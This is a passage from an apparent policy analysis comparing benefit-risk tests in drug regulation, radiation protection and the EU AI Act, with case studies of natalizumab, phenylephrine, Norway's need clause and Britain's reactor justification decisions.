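FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains how the agency now reads the law. A drug must be effective, with substantial evidence of the claimed effect, and it must be safe. Because every drug can do harm, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks, as it does for the highest-risk devices.

The FDA approves a drug only if there is substantial evidence of its effect and B > R. It applies no fixed limit T. Drug law therefore weighs benefit against risk and also requires proof of effect, so product Y can pass and product X cannot.

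The proof requirement matters because regulators seldom know a drug's benefit in advance. If they did, they could reject a drug that does nothing because it carried any risk at all. Suppose a new sleeping pill has a risk of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of providing a benefit of 40. Its expected benefit is 4, so a regulator who weighed only expectations would approve it, despite a nine-in-ten chance that it does nothing. The requirement of substantial evidence keeps the pill off the market until a trial has shown that it works. This spares patients ineffective pills but makes them wait longer for effective ones. Most of the argument over the 1962 law is about which of these two effects matters more.

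European law also treats efficacy as a condition separate from safety. Under Article 26 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code for human medicines, regulators must refuse a drug if its balance of benefits and risks is unfavourable or if the applicant has not sufficiently substantiated its therapeutic efficacy. Before a 2004 revision, the first ground was that the drug was harmful in normal use. The revision kept the separate test of efficacy.

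EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave final approval to the directive's replacement on 25 November 2026, and that the new law is set to enter into force on 23 December, with most provisions applying from December 2028. The existing rules continue until then, according to *EU Pharma Package* (2026) by the law firm Arthur Cox.

Article 47 of the compromise text that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated in February keeps both grounds for refusal: an unfavourable benefit-risk balance, and a failure to demonstrate quality, safety or efficacy. It also requires refusal, with some exceptions, if the applicant has not sufficiently addressed the drug's environmental risks. These risks are outside the benefit-risk balance, so a great benefit to patients does not automatically prevent refusal on this ground. The text requires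 less proof in exceptional circumstances, when a company with good reasons for being unable to supply comprehensive data can receive an authorisation with conditions, which regulators must reassess within two years.

### FDA's framework, filled in for natalizumab

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured way of comparing benefits and risks, and added that this did not change the criteria for approval. The resulting form has one row each for the condition, current treatments, benefit, and risk and risk management, plus a space for the overall conclusion. Reviewers enter the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other, and they assign no scores.

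The case of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis (MS), shows what each row of FDA's form is for, though it predates the form. Natalizumab is an antibody that stops certain immune cells from entering the brain, where in MS they attack the insulation around nerves. FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of trial data. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that often kills and leaves many survivors severely disabled.

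In the row for the condition, reviewers record how serious the disease is, whom it affects and which symptoms matter most to patients. Relapsing MS usually begins in early adulthood and causes attacks of symptoms such as blindness in one eye or weakness in the legs, and disability often builds up over the years. The uncertainty is about the disease's natural course, because some people with MS do well for decades without treatment, and in 2006 doctors had no reliable way to identify them.

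The row for current treatments covers approved drugs, off-label drugs and non-drug treatments. Reviewers ask how well these work, how safe they are and which patients they don't help. The standard MS drugs of the time, interferon beta and glatiramer acetate, cut relapses by roughly a third, so many patients kept having attacks. Nobody knew how safely natalizumab could be combined with them. Both MS patients who developed PML in the trials had also been taking interferon, so it was unclear whether natalizumab was dangerous on its own.

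To judge benefit, reviewers look at how the trials were designed, whether they measured something patients care about, how large the effect was, how long it lasted, and whether some group of patients gains much more than the average. *A Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Natalizumab for Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (Polman et al., 2006) followed 942 patients for two years. Patients on placebo had 0.73 relapses a year and those on natalizumab had 0.23, a reduction of 68%. In the placebo group, 29% had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 17% in the natalizumab group. The effect was large and the trial was well controlled, so most of the remaining doubt was about longer use, since patients may take the drug for far more than two years.

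In the last of the four rows, on risk, reviewers assess how severe and likely the harm is, whether doctors can predict or reverse it, and how good the safety data are. They also judge whether the proposed precautions would work in ordinary practice. To estimate the risk of PML, Yousry and colleagues examined more than 3,000 people who had received natalizumab in trials (*Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, 2006). They confirmed the three known cases, one of them in a patient with Crohn's disease, and found no more. That gave a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

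By these figures, giving natalizumab to 1,000 patients for 18 months would prevent roughly (0.73 − 0.23) × 1.5 × 1,000 = 750 relapses and cause about one case of PML. If the PML risk were at the top of its confidence interval, the drug would prevent 268 relapses for each case. Over two years, about 120 fewer patients would suffer lasting worsening. No calculation can settle how many relapses are worth one brain infection, and FDA did not use one. Its advisers heard from patients, many of whom wanted the drug back, and recommended returning it to the market.

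FDA let natalizumab back on sale in June 2006, but only through registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres. Patients had to be told of the risk before enrolling, and a nurse checked them for new symptoms before each monthly infusion. FDA approved the drug for use by itself, generally for patients who had not done well on other treatments. These restrictions could not prevent every case of PML, but they kept the drug away from people with less to gain and gave doctors a better chance of catching the infection early.

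The estimate held up fairly well. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, counted 212 cases among about 99,600 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, which is twice the first estimate but within its interval. They also found that the risk varied enormously between patients. It was at most 0.09 per 1,000 for those without antibodies to the virus, and about 11 per 1,000 for those who had the antibodies, had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. The drug's balance of benefit and risk was therefore much better for some patients than for others, and a blood test could now help doctors tell which patients were which.

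FDA lists this sort of targeting as one way to make the balance favourable when a drug has serious risks. The agency tolerates more risk, and more uncertainty about both risk and benefit, when a disease is serious and patients have few other options. It tolerates less for a minor illness with good treatments, or for a preventive drug that healthy people will take. FDA accepts less data when the need is large, but even for rare and serious diseases, where trials are small, it still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness.

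Under the guidance, FDA also weighs benefit and risk for the whole population that would receive the drug, and may refuse one that some informed patients would choose to take. For opioid painkillers and other controlled substances, it counts the harm from misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never patients. For vaccines and other drugs against infectious disease, it considers the risk of transmission. Drug regulators can therefore consider harm to third parties, although they usually have a defined group of patients to start from.

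### Phenylephrine: a safe drug that does not work

Phenylephrine is a decongestant in many American cold remedies. Companies can sell it without a prescription under a monograph, a federal rule that lists permitted ingredients so that each product does not need its own application. Its use in pills grew after 2006, when federal law moved pseudoephedrine, an older decongestant, behind the pharmacy counter because people were making methamphetamine from it.

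The gut and liver break down nearly all swallowed phenylephrine before it can reach the nose. Meltzer and colleagues (2015), in *Oral Phenylephrine HCl for Nasal Congestion in Seasonal Allergic Rhinitis*, gave 539 adults with hay fever a placebo or one of four doses of the drug, from the usual 10 milligrams to 40. No dose relieved congestion significantly better than the placebo.

In September 2023, FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously that the evidence did not support the approved dose of oral phenylephrine, a nasal decongestant. They also agreed that the data did not show a higher dose to be safe and effective, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph* notes. In November 2024, FDA proposed removing the ingredient from the OTC monograph. Healio's *FDA proposes removing oral phenylephrine from nasal decongestants* (2024) reports that the reason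 was efficacy, not safety, and that the agency had reviewed both the decades-old studies that once supported the drug and newer ones.

Oral phenylephrine carries little risk and, as far as trials have shown, no benefit. Most of the loss is not counted in R, because it consists of wasted money and delay in taking something that works. American shops sold about 242 million packages of products containing the drug in 2022, for roughly $1.76 billion, or about $7 each. Not all of that money was wasted, because many of the products also contain a painkiller or another active ingredient. But small losses across so many packages create the same problem as the hundred copies of product X, on a much larger scale.

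The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents the manufacturers, objected. It argued that nothing published since an earlier FDA review in 2007 justified a change, as RAPS's *FDA proposes removing oral phenylephrine from use* reports, and that phenylephrine was the only oral decongestant people could buy without restrictions. Access matters only if the drug works. Colds and hay fever get better and worse without treatment, so it takes a placebo-controlled trial to settle whether the drug works, even when millions of customers are satisfied.

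Oral phenylephrine is still on sale. As of late July 2026, nearly three years after the unanimous vote, the order to ban it was still a proposal and companies could keep selling it, according to FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine*. The comment period ended in May 2025, and the ban would take effect a year after a final order. Demanding proof of benefit before a product goes on sale is much easier than removing the product afterwards.

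### Norway's need clause

The FDA considers existing treatments when it evaluates a drug, but it can approve a tenth painkiller that is no better than the other nine. For many years, Norway could refuse such a drug because a clause in its drug law, the *behovsparagraf*, allowed only products that the country needed to be sold.

The regulator compared each new drug with those already available. If B0 and R0 are the benefit and risk of the best existing drug, and B1 and R1 those of the new one, the clause required roughly that B1 − R1 be greater than B0 − R0, or that the new drug help patients whom existing drugs did not. Unlike American device clearance, the clause required an improvement on existing products, so a drug could fail even if it did far more good than harm.

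Brooks and Geyer (2016), in *Whatever happened to the Norwegian medical need clause?*, write that the clause let the regulator keep the number of products very low while encouraging price competition. They add that people credited it with steering companies towards drugs that added real value. Some researchers also partly credit it for Norway's low rate of antibiotic resistance, because the regulator admitted few antibiotics. The evidence for these effects is mostly historical. Norway differed from its neighbours in other ways, and its market was too small to redirect the world's drug research alone.

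If the claim about prices is right, Norway left enough competition to limit the protection that a need test can give the first company. But the clause could also keep out useful drugs, because patients who do badly on one drug often do well on a close relative, and nobody can always tell in advance which relative will be useful. A regulator who rejects the fourth drug in a class is also relying on the makers of the other three never to run short.

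Norway dropped the clause in 1994, when it joined the European Economic Area and took on the EU's rules for medicines. Those rules allow regulators to refuse a medicine on grounds such as quality, safety and efficacy, but not lack of need. The clause ended because of a trade agreement, so its end is weak evidence of whether it worked.

Medical need now affects pricing and rewards rather than approval. Brooks and Geyer compare the clause with policies that link a drug's price to its added value, which indirectly limit the number of drugs in use. The new EU law also rewards drugs that meet a need. Arthur Cox describes a voucher, worth an extra year of data protection, for antimicrobials that act against multi-drug-resistant organisms and bring a significant clinical benefit. A drug that doesn't address an unmet need can still be sold in Europe, but its maker doesn't get the reward.

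### Does proof of effectiveness cost more than it saves?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), and anyone proposing an FDA-style regulator of AI has to answer a version of it. He found that the number of new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient new to the market) that companies introduced each year fell from about 40 before the law to about 16 after it.

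To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman built a statistical model of the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the prescription market a couple of years earlier. The model fitted those years well and predicted that introductions would stay at roughly the same level after the law. Peltzman attributed the whole gap between predicted and actual introductions to the law.

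He then asked how the public had benefited. He reasoned that if many of the earlier drugs had been useless, doctors and patients should have discovered this and stopped buying them, so sales of new drugs should have held up better once the law had screened out the bad ones. He found little sign of this. He estimated that consumers lost far more from useful drugs that never arrived than they saved on ineffective ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

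Peltzman's measure of waste is the weakest part of his argument, because it depends on buyers noticing when a drug fails. The case of phenylephrine suggests that they may not notice for decades, and Upjohn's customers were also content with Panalba. The review of older drugs, which relied on controlled evidence instead of sales, found a much larger problem than Peltzman's method did, although its 32% is a share of products, not of spending.

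Critics also disputed his count. New introductions had been falling for several years before 1962, and the easy discoveries of the antibiotic age may have been running out. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors everywhere, and would have done so without a new American law. A count of new chemical entities also gives the same weight to a breakthrough and a slight variation on an old drug, so the number of drugs could fall by more than half without nearly as large a loss in health.

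Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had no formal efficacy requirement for most of the 1960s. The number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects worldwide causes, American regulation roughly halved the number of new drugs per research dollar. That is a large loss, but Peltzman had blamed the law for the entire decline. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of requiring proof of effectiveness, because the same law gave the FDA control over human trials and ended automatic clearance.

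Later evidence mostly concerns the speed of review. In 1992 Congress let FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and decisions came much faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the quicker access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that FDA later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. Delay therefore does serious harm, as Peltzman's supporters say. But most of this gain came without lowering the standard of proof, so the figures support hiring more reviewers at least as much as accepting weaker evidence.

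The effects of going without large trials are harder to observe. FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes products that looked promising in mid-sized trials and then disappointed in bigger ones. Fourteen failed on effectiveness, one on safety and seven on both. FDA picked the cases to make a point, so they can't show how common such failures are, but they show that promising early results can mislead careful people.

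Accelerated approval, the route by which natalizumab first reached patients, provides a broader test. FDA lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market because of an early sign that it should help, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company has to confirm the benefit afterwards. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, looked at 46 approved uses of cancer drugs at least five years after approval. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit, in length or quality of life, for 20 of them. Some of the patients treated early for those 20 uses will have gained time they would otherwise have lost. For many of the other 26, patients put up with side effects, and someone paid for the treatment, without anyone knowing whether the benefit justified it.

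The amount of proof required might sensibly depend on the disease. FDA's usual statistical standard allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect passes a trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold that would minimize total harm to patients, counting both useless drugs that pass and useful drugs that fail. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than current practice. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on how the model weighs a missed cure against a useless treatment. Still, even at the pancreatic cancer threshold, a useless drug would fail its trial about three times in four.

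## Radiation: a benefit case required however small the dose

Drug law requires proof of benefit partly because no medicine is entirely safe. Radiation protection applies the same reasoning to much smaller risks. Anyone introducing a new use of radiation must show that it does more good than harm, even if nobody would receive more than a tiny fraction of the legal dose limit. Regulators can still refuse a use that is beneficial overall if it would exceed that limit.

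### Justification, optimisation and dose limits

Most countries base their radiation laws on the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts. The ICRP (2007) built its current recommendations, known as Publication 103, on three principles:

- Justification: a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should bring more benefit than harm.
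- Optimisation: operators should keep doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
- Dose limits: no one's total dose from planned, regulated sources may exceed a set level, normally 1 millisievert (mSv) a year for a member of the public and 20 mSv for a worker. The millisievert is a unit of dose that reflects the likely harm to the body.

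For most uses of radiation, this amounts to the two-condition rule plus optimisation. The limits exist because a reactor could bring a net benefit to millions of people while giving a few of its neighbours a dangerous dose. Justification rules out a source that exposes everyone to very little radiation but has no good reason to exist.

Dose limits do not apply to patients because, as the ICRP explains in *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007), they would often do more harm than good. A limit low enough for the public would rule out most radiotherapy. Doctors still have to justify the exposure, so the weighing rule applies to medical treatment.

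The ICRP requires only that benefit outweigh harm. It considered searching for the best alternative to be beyond the job of radiation authorities, partly because radiation is often a small part of what is at stake. A new source therefore doesn't have to pass a need test like the one Norway applied to drugs.

### Why a dose below the limit still needs a reason

High doses of radiation clearly cause cancer. At a few millisieverts, any effect is too small for researchers to distinguish from the normal rate of cancer. For planning purposes, the ICRP uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose and that no dose is free of risk. Under this model, the risk of fatal cancer is about 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv), so a dose of 1 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 20,000.

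On this assumption, the limit does not separate safe doses from dangerous ones. Someone who receives 1 mSv every year has an annual risk 50 times the one-in-a-million level below which HSE calls a risk broadly acceptable. A source with no benefit fails the justification test at every dose, because B = 0 cannot exceed k × d. If radiation did no harm below some threshold, R would be zero there, and a useless source would be pointless but harmless.

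Suppose a company sells a glowing bracelet that gives its wearer 0.01 mSv a year, a hundredth of the public limit. The wearer's added risk is one in two million. If ten million people wear one, the model implies five deaths for every year of wear. The ICRP warns against using such sums as predictions, because the uncertainty about tiny doses is too great. But they show why a regulator who accepts the model can't dismiss a dose just because it is small.

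European law has a floor, but it works differently from Fischhoff's. Directive 2013/59/Euratom lets regulators exempt uses from most controls, including inspections and licences, if the dose to people is around 0.01 mSv a year or less. The type of use must still be justified, however small the dose.

The linear model is contested, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its reliance on the model. If regulators adopted a threshold instead, they would have much less reason to examine a product like the bracelet. A threshold would change their view of reactors less, because an accident could expose people to doses far above any plausible threshold.

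### Uses that the rules refuse outright

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear technology, wrote the justification principle into its basic safety standards, GSR Part 3. Its guide *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014) explains how governments should apply the principle. The standards treat some uses as unjustified from the start. Companies may not deliberately add radioactive material to food, drink, cosmetics or anything else that people swallow, inhale or put on their skin, except for justified medical purposes. The standards also rule out frivolous uses in consumer products such as toys and jewellery, and X-raying people for art or publicity.

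A manufacturer can't get a radioactive toy approved by showing that its dose is far below the limit. The standards don't rule out processes that make a product temporarily radioactive. For example, suppliers bombard topaz with neutrons to turn it blue, and must then store the stones until the radioactivity has decayed. According to the IAEA, skin burns are not uncommon among people who handle or wear gemstones that suppliers haven't stored for long enough.

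In 1965, the US Atomic Energy Commission issued a policy on consumer products, which its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, revised in its *Consumer Product Policy Statement* (2014). Under the original policy, approval depended on both the radiation dose and the product's usefulness. The Atomic Energy Commission did not plan to study every product's benefits closely, but usefulness could decide whether a product was approved if its benefit was doubtful and it might end up in many homes. The policy named toys, novelties and adornments as products whose benefit might be only marginal.

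NRC regulations make the same distinction for products lit by tritium, a mildly radioactive form of hydrogen. People can own many of these products without a licence, but the exemption does not cover toys, adornments or products with a mainly frivolous purpose. Even if a gun sight and a bracelet contained the same amount of tritium and gave the same negligible dose, only the gun sight would qualify for the exemption.

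These bans rest on a judgement that amusement and decoration have little value. European device law is more permissive about coloured contact lenses and lets wearers decide for themselves whether the lenses are worth a small risk. An adult who wants a glowing bracelet could fairly ask why she can't make the same choice. The best answer is that the bracelets also expose other people, including the workers who make them, children who break them open and people who live near the dumps where millions of them end up.

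### A full decision: the Rolls-Royce reactor

Most proposals are harder to judge than one for a radioactive toy. In Britain, the Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004 require a government decision before anyone can introduce a new class of practice, meaning a kind of activity that exposes people to radiation. The Department of Energy and Climate Change (2010) told Parliament that the decision depends on whether the social, economic and other benefits outweigh the harm to health.

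In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for a decision on a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR. Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, approved it in March 2026, 20 months later. The government published her reasons in *The Secretary of State’s decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*. The main findings were:

| Subject | Finding | Not yet known |
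|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Emissions similar to those of renewables and far below those of fossil fuels | The effect of the smaller core on fuel efficiency |
| Energy and jobs | Up to 1.5 gigawatts from the first project, and up to 3,000 jobs on site at the peak of construction | The cost of the electricity |
| Public dose | Below 0.3 mSv a year for the most exposed people | The final dose |
| Accidents | Low risk, though a large nuclear accident could cost tens of billions of pounds | The exact radiological impact |
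| Waste | About ten tonnes of spent fuel every 18 months, and more high-level waste per unit of energy than large reactors produce | The total volume for deep disposal |

Reynolds concluded that the benefits outweighed the detriments, but she did not add up each side and compare the totals. Several of the figures could not have been used in such a sum. The public dose, for example, is a limit that regulators impose on new nuclear sites, not an estimate of what this reactor will emit. At the ICRP's rate, that limit of 0.3 mSv a year means a risk of about 1 in 67,000 for the most exposed people, which is low but well above HSE's one in a million.

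Reynolds accepted that the health detriment would be very limited partly because the nuclear and environmental regulators would later hold any reactor within the dose limits. In the earlier notation, she assumed R ≤ T when deciding whether B > R. That assumption is reasonable for a technology with a long record and experienced inspectors, but it would be riskier if nobody had yet shown how to measure R or enforce T.

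The government received 50 responses to an eight-week consultation on the application. Five raised concerns about radiation and health, citing studies or experts' views, and three worried about costs. Others pointed out that Britain has no deep repository for the waste, or raised the risks of terrorism, flooding and harm to rivers and seas. The government replied that spent fuel could stay in interim storage for decades, that its scientific advisers had found no clear evidence of harm to health near nuclear sites, and that later reviews would deal with local effects.

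The consultation asked whether the reactor belonged to a new class, whether the definition of that class was suitable, and whether the application contained enough information, but not whether the benefits outweighed the detriments. The government had expected to consult again on its proposed decision, but did not because it thought the evidence was clear enough. The public therefore had no formal chance to comment on the balance of benefits and detriments before Reynolds made the decision. Parliament still had to approve regulations to give the decision effect, and the Lords debated them in committee on 7 July, as Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records.

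### The 2010 decisions and the demand for an inquiry

Britain's first reactor decisions under these regulations took longer and met more organised opposition. The government invited the industry to submit designs in March 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for UK ABWR*. In October 2010 it approved two large reactors, Areva's EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000, and published *The reasons for the Secretary of State’s Decision as Justifying Authority* (2010) for each. The regulations for the EPR came into force on 30 November, 32 months after the invitation.

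The Nuclear Industry Association had drafted this application too. Its chairman, Lord Jenkin, told the House of Lords that some of those involved "thought that we would never see the end of it" (Parallel Parliament, *Justification Decision (Generation of Electricity by the EPR Nuclear Reactor) Regulations 2010*, 2010).

Opponents mostly wanted someone independent to test the application. In early 2010 about 90 academics, politicians and technical experts called for an inquiry, according to the campaign group Stop Hinkley. Objectors writing in the New Statesman (2010) argued that the government had not resolved questions about attacks on reactors, radioactive waste, radiation risk and decommissioning. The regulations allowed an inquiry, but the energy secretary decided that one would not be "expedient". The chair of NFLA, a group of local councils opposed to nuclear power, said he was "extremely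 disappointed" and complained that the government had not even acknowledged the group's repeated calls.

The objectors had a fair point about procedure. The industry wrote the case for its own reactors, and a minister whose department was responsible for energy policy judged it. In 2020 the government moved decisions on nuclear power to the environment secretary, which separates approving reactors from promoting them, though not by much. By the time Reynolds decided, the state had granted the Rolls-Royce project up to £210 million, and a public company had chosen the design as its preferred one for a site in Wales.

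### One decision for a whole class

A justification decision covers a class of practice, not each machine or building. The Rolls-Royce decision does not name a site or cap the number of reactors, and later developers can rely on it. The EPR decision also covers developments of the design that are similar enough that the balance of benefits and detriments does not materially differ. Deciding by class saves regulators from asking the same question repeatedly and lets them consider what happens if a practice spreads. A product-by-product rule could miss the total loss from a hundred copies of the same product.

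The effect of requiring a benefit case depends heavily on how broadly the government defines the class it covers. The UK government's independent *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) pointed out that the maker of a new CT scanner has to meet technical and safety standards but need not prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. Reactor makers have had to make the case for each design since 2009, when the energy secretary decided that four proposed reactors were too different for a single decision. A broad class makes approval less work, but can let a poor design through because better designs in the class are beneficial. This is less of a problem in medicine because a doctor also has to justify the scan for each patient.

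The current rules treat older practices more leniently. A class of practice counts as new only if nobody carried it out in Britain before 6 February 2018 and no earlier decision has justified it. Older medical devices in the United States are treated similarly, although British ministers can review an existing class when important new evidence appears about its benefits or harms.

The ICRP leaves the decision to governments or national authorities because the people who bear the risk may gain nothing from the activity that causes it. A patient can weigh a scan's risk against her own need for a diagnosis, but people downwind of a reactor can't individually refuse their dose, and some of those who may have to look after its waste have not been born. The authorities should look for an overall benefit to society, and the ICRP accepts that not every individual will benefit. Fischhoff wanted benefits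 to outweigh risks for each person, but the dose limits and optimisation at least restrict how much harm anyone has to accept for the sake of others.

### Whether the review ever refuses a reactor

Britain has approved all four reactor designs on which it has reached a decision: the EPR, the AP1000, Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR and now the Rolls-Royce design. Critics can reasonably doubt that a minister would refuse a major project that the government already supports. After an error was found in reports on spent fuel disposal, the government rechecked its 2010 approvals against the corrected figures and found no substantive effect. Perhaps the benefits were so large that the error could not matter, but it is also possible that few facts about waste would have changed the outcome.

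The taskforce thought the step was redundant for ordinary reactors and wanted to remove it for them. Safety and environmental regulators later examine the same issues in more detail, and the taskforce found it implausible that a reactor with planning permission and a nuclear site licence could fail the justification test. It reported that justification can add up to two years of work, and costs the environment department about £750,000 per application and developers up to the same amount. Most countries with nuclear power, including the United States, Canada, France and Japan, have no separate process.

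A defender of the requirement can reply that a record without refusals is weak evidence against it, because companies seldom spend years preparing an application they expect to lose. The ban on radioactive toys, for example, may stop manufacturers from designing them, so there would be no applications to refuse. The procedure also makes a minister publish reasons that opponents can attack. How much this helps depends on the quality of the reasons, and the taskforce described many decisions as high-level summaries of the benefits of nuclear power with boilerplate about law and reactor designs.

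The taskforce's argument is strong for reactors of a familiar type, because British energy policy already treats nuclear power as necessary and planners apply that policy. Removing the separate step would still leave a judgement about benefit in national policy. The argument would not work for a technology whose benefits no government had examined. The argument also assumes that the earlier judgement stays correct, and the benefits of reactors can arrive very late. In March 2026, more than 15 years after the EPR decision, the first British EPR had not started operating or creating radiation risks, but it had already taken money and time.

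The government published its reply to the taskforce, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), on the same day as the Rolls-Royce decision. It agreed with the aim of cutting duplication and plans to submit a single application for all light-water reactors, which include all four approved designs, as Truman explains in *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*. It then plans to simplify the process for other types, and it has not ruled out changing the law if these steps are not enough. If the application succeeds, the next company with a light-water design will not have to argue that its reactor is worth having, but a company with a lead-cooled design may still have to.

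## AI rules in force: European risk acceptance and US government use

A company that wants to build a new kind of reactor in Britain has to argue that the reactor is worth having. The European Union's AI Act does not require a similar argument from a company that sells software for screening job applicants, although it classes that software as high-risk. US federal agencies must document the expected benefit before they use AI for similarly important decisions, but since 2025 they no longer have to show that the benefit exceeds the risk.

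### Article 9 of the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates most AI according to its use. It bans some uses and sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and for AI in products that already need safety checks. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed these requirements to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in those products.

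*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, as amended in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Under paragraph 5, these measures must ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

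The article does not require the provider to weigh that risk against a benefit. Paragraph 6 comes closest, by requiring testing to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The maker of hiring software could meet this requirement by showing that the software ranks applicants consistently and reaches the accuracy target the maker set. The maker would not have to show that employers who use the software hire better people, or treat applicants more fairly, than employers who read the applications themselves.

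Article 9 is therefore a risk-only rule, in which the provider sets the limit T. The R that it compares with T is also incomplete, because paragraph 3 confines the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, paragraph 3 excludes a serious risk from the judgement of acceptability if no design change or warning could reduce it, and Article 9 has no weighing of risks against benefits in which that risk might be considered instead.

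Benefits count elsewhere in the Act. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Article 5 bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child. Before relying on an exception, police must consider how much harm would follow if they did not use the system, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone involved. European legislators thus required case-by-case weighing for one exceptionally intrusive use, but not for ordinary high-risk systems.

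### What happened to the device law's benefit test

The Commission could easily have included a benefit test, because it took much of the original wording from a law that has one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, compared the Commission's 2021 proposal with the EU Medical Device Regulation. Both required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The device law defines this as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the AI proposal omitted that definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino could not find out why.

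A plausible reason is that the comparison is much harder to defend outside medicine. The patient who bears a device's risk usually gets its benefit too, and both concern health. With hiring software, the employer saves time and the applicant bears the risk of an unfair rejection. If the employer's savings could make that risk acceptable, a provider could justify more discrimination by selling to employers who would save more time. Another possible reason is that the Act is modelled on Europe's general product laws, which require manufacturers of toys or machinery to show that their products are safe but don't require them to show that anyone needs them.

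In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an amendment under which testing would include weighing risk-management measures against the system's potential benefits and goals. The final version of the paragraph on testing keeps the amendment's phrase "most appropriate and targeted risk management measures" but not the weighing. This is less of a rejection of a benefit requirement than it looks, because the amendment was about whether a safeguard would reduce the system's usefulness too much, not whether the system was useful enough to sell.

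Lawyers who want to read economics into the final text often treat these two comparisons as one. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, for example, interprets "acceptable residual risk" through the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. That principle excuses a provider from a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a hiring tool has a risk of 8, below the limit of 10, and a benefit of 5. One more safeguard would lower the risk by 1 but impose a burden of 20, so the provider can reasonably leave it out. The tool then goes on sale even though its risk exceeds its benefit by 3, because nobody has compared the two.

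Some commentators argue that "acceptable" is loose enough to also cover weighing a system's risks against its benefits. On their reading, a provider could accept somewhat more risk from a system that helps diagnose cancer than from one that helps steer a pleasure boat. Others reply that the Act is built around preventing harm and mentions benefits too rarely for a court to infer a general duty to weigh them. The second view fits the text better. The Act does list support for innovation among its aims. That might persuade a court to let a provider mention benefits, but it is a poor basis for requiring a provider to prove them.

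Leaving the weighing out of the rule doesn't stop companies from doing it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that when the Commission insisted that device makers reduce risks without regard to cost, some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. They think it is better to make these judgements in the open. They also take seriously the objection that the seller's engineers lack the standing and neutrality to judge social value, so they want regulators and affected groups to take part. Any benefit case would have to meet that condition, which is demanding because most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems.

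Prainsack and Forgó (2024), in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, criticise the Act for two effects of ignoring benefit. It could hinder applications whose public value outweighs their risks, and it doesn't distinguish innovation that helps society from innovation that only makes money. In the earlier table, this means the Act may reject product Y and that it approves product X. An exception rule would address only the first problem, and a two-condition rule would address only the second. Prainsack and Forgó prefer a structured assessment of public value, which is high when a use brings clear public benefits and little risk of serious, undue harm to anyone. An online tool for assessing uses of data this way has existed since October 2023, so the idea is at least specific enough to try.

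### The draft standard on AI risk management

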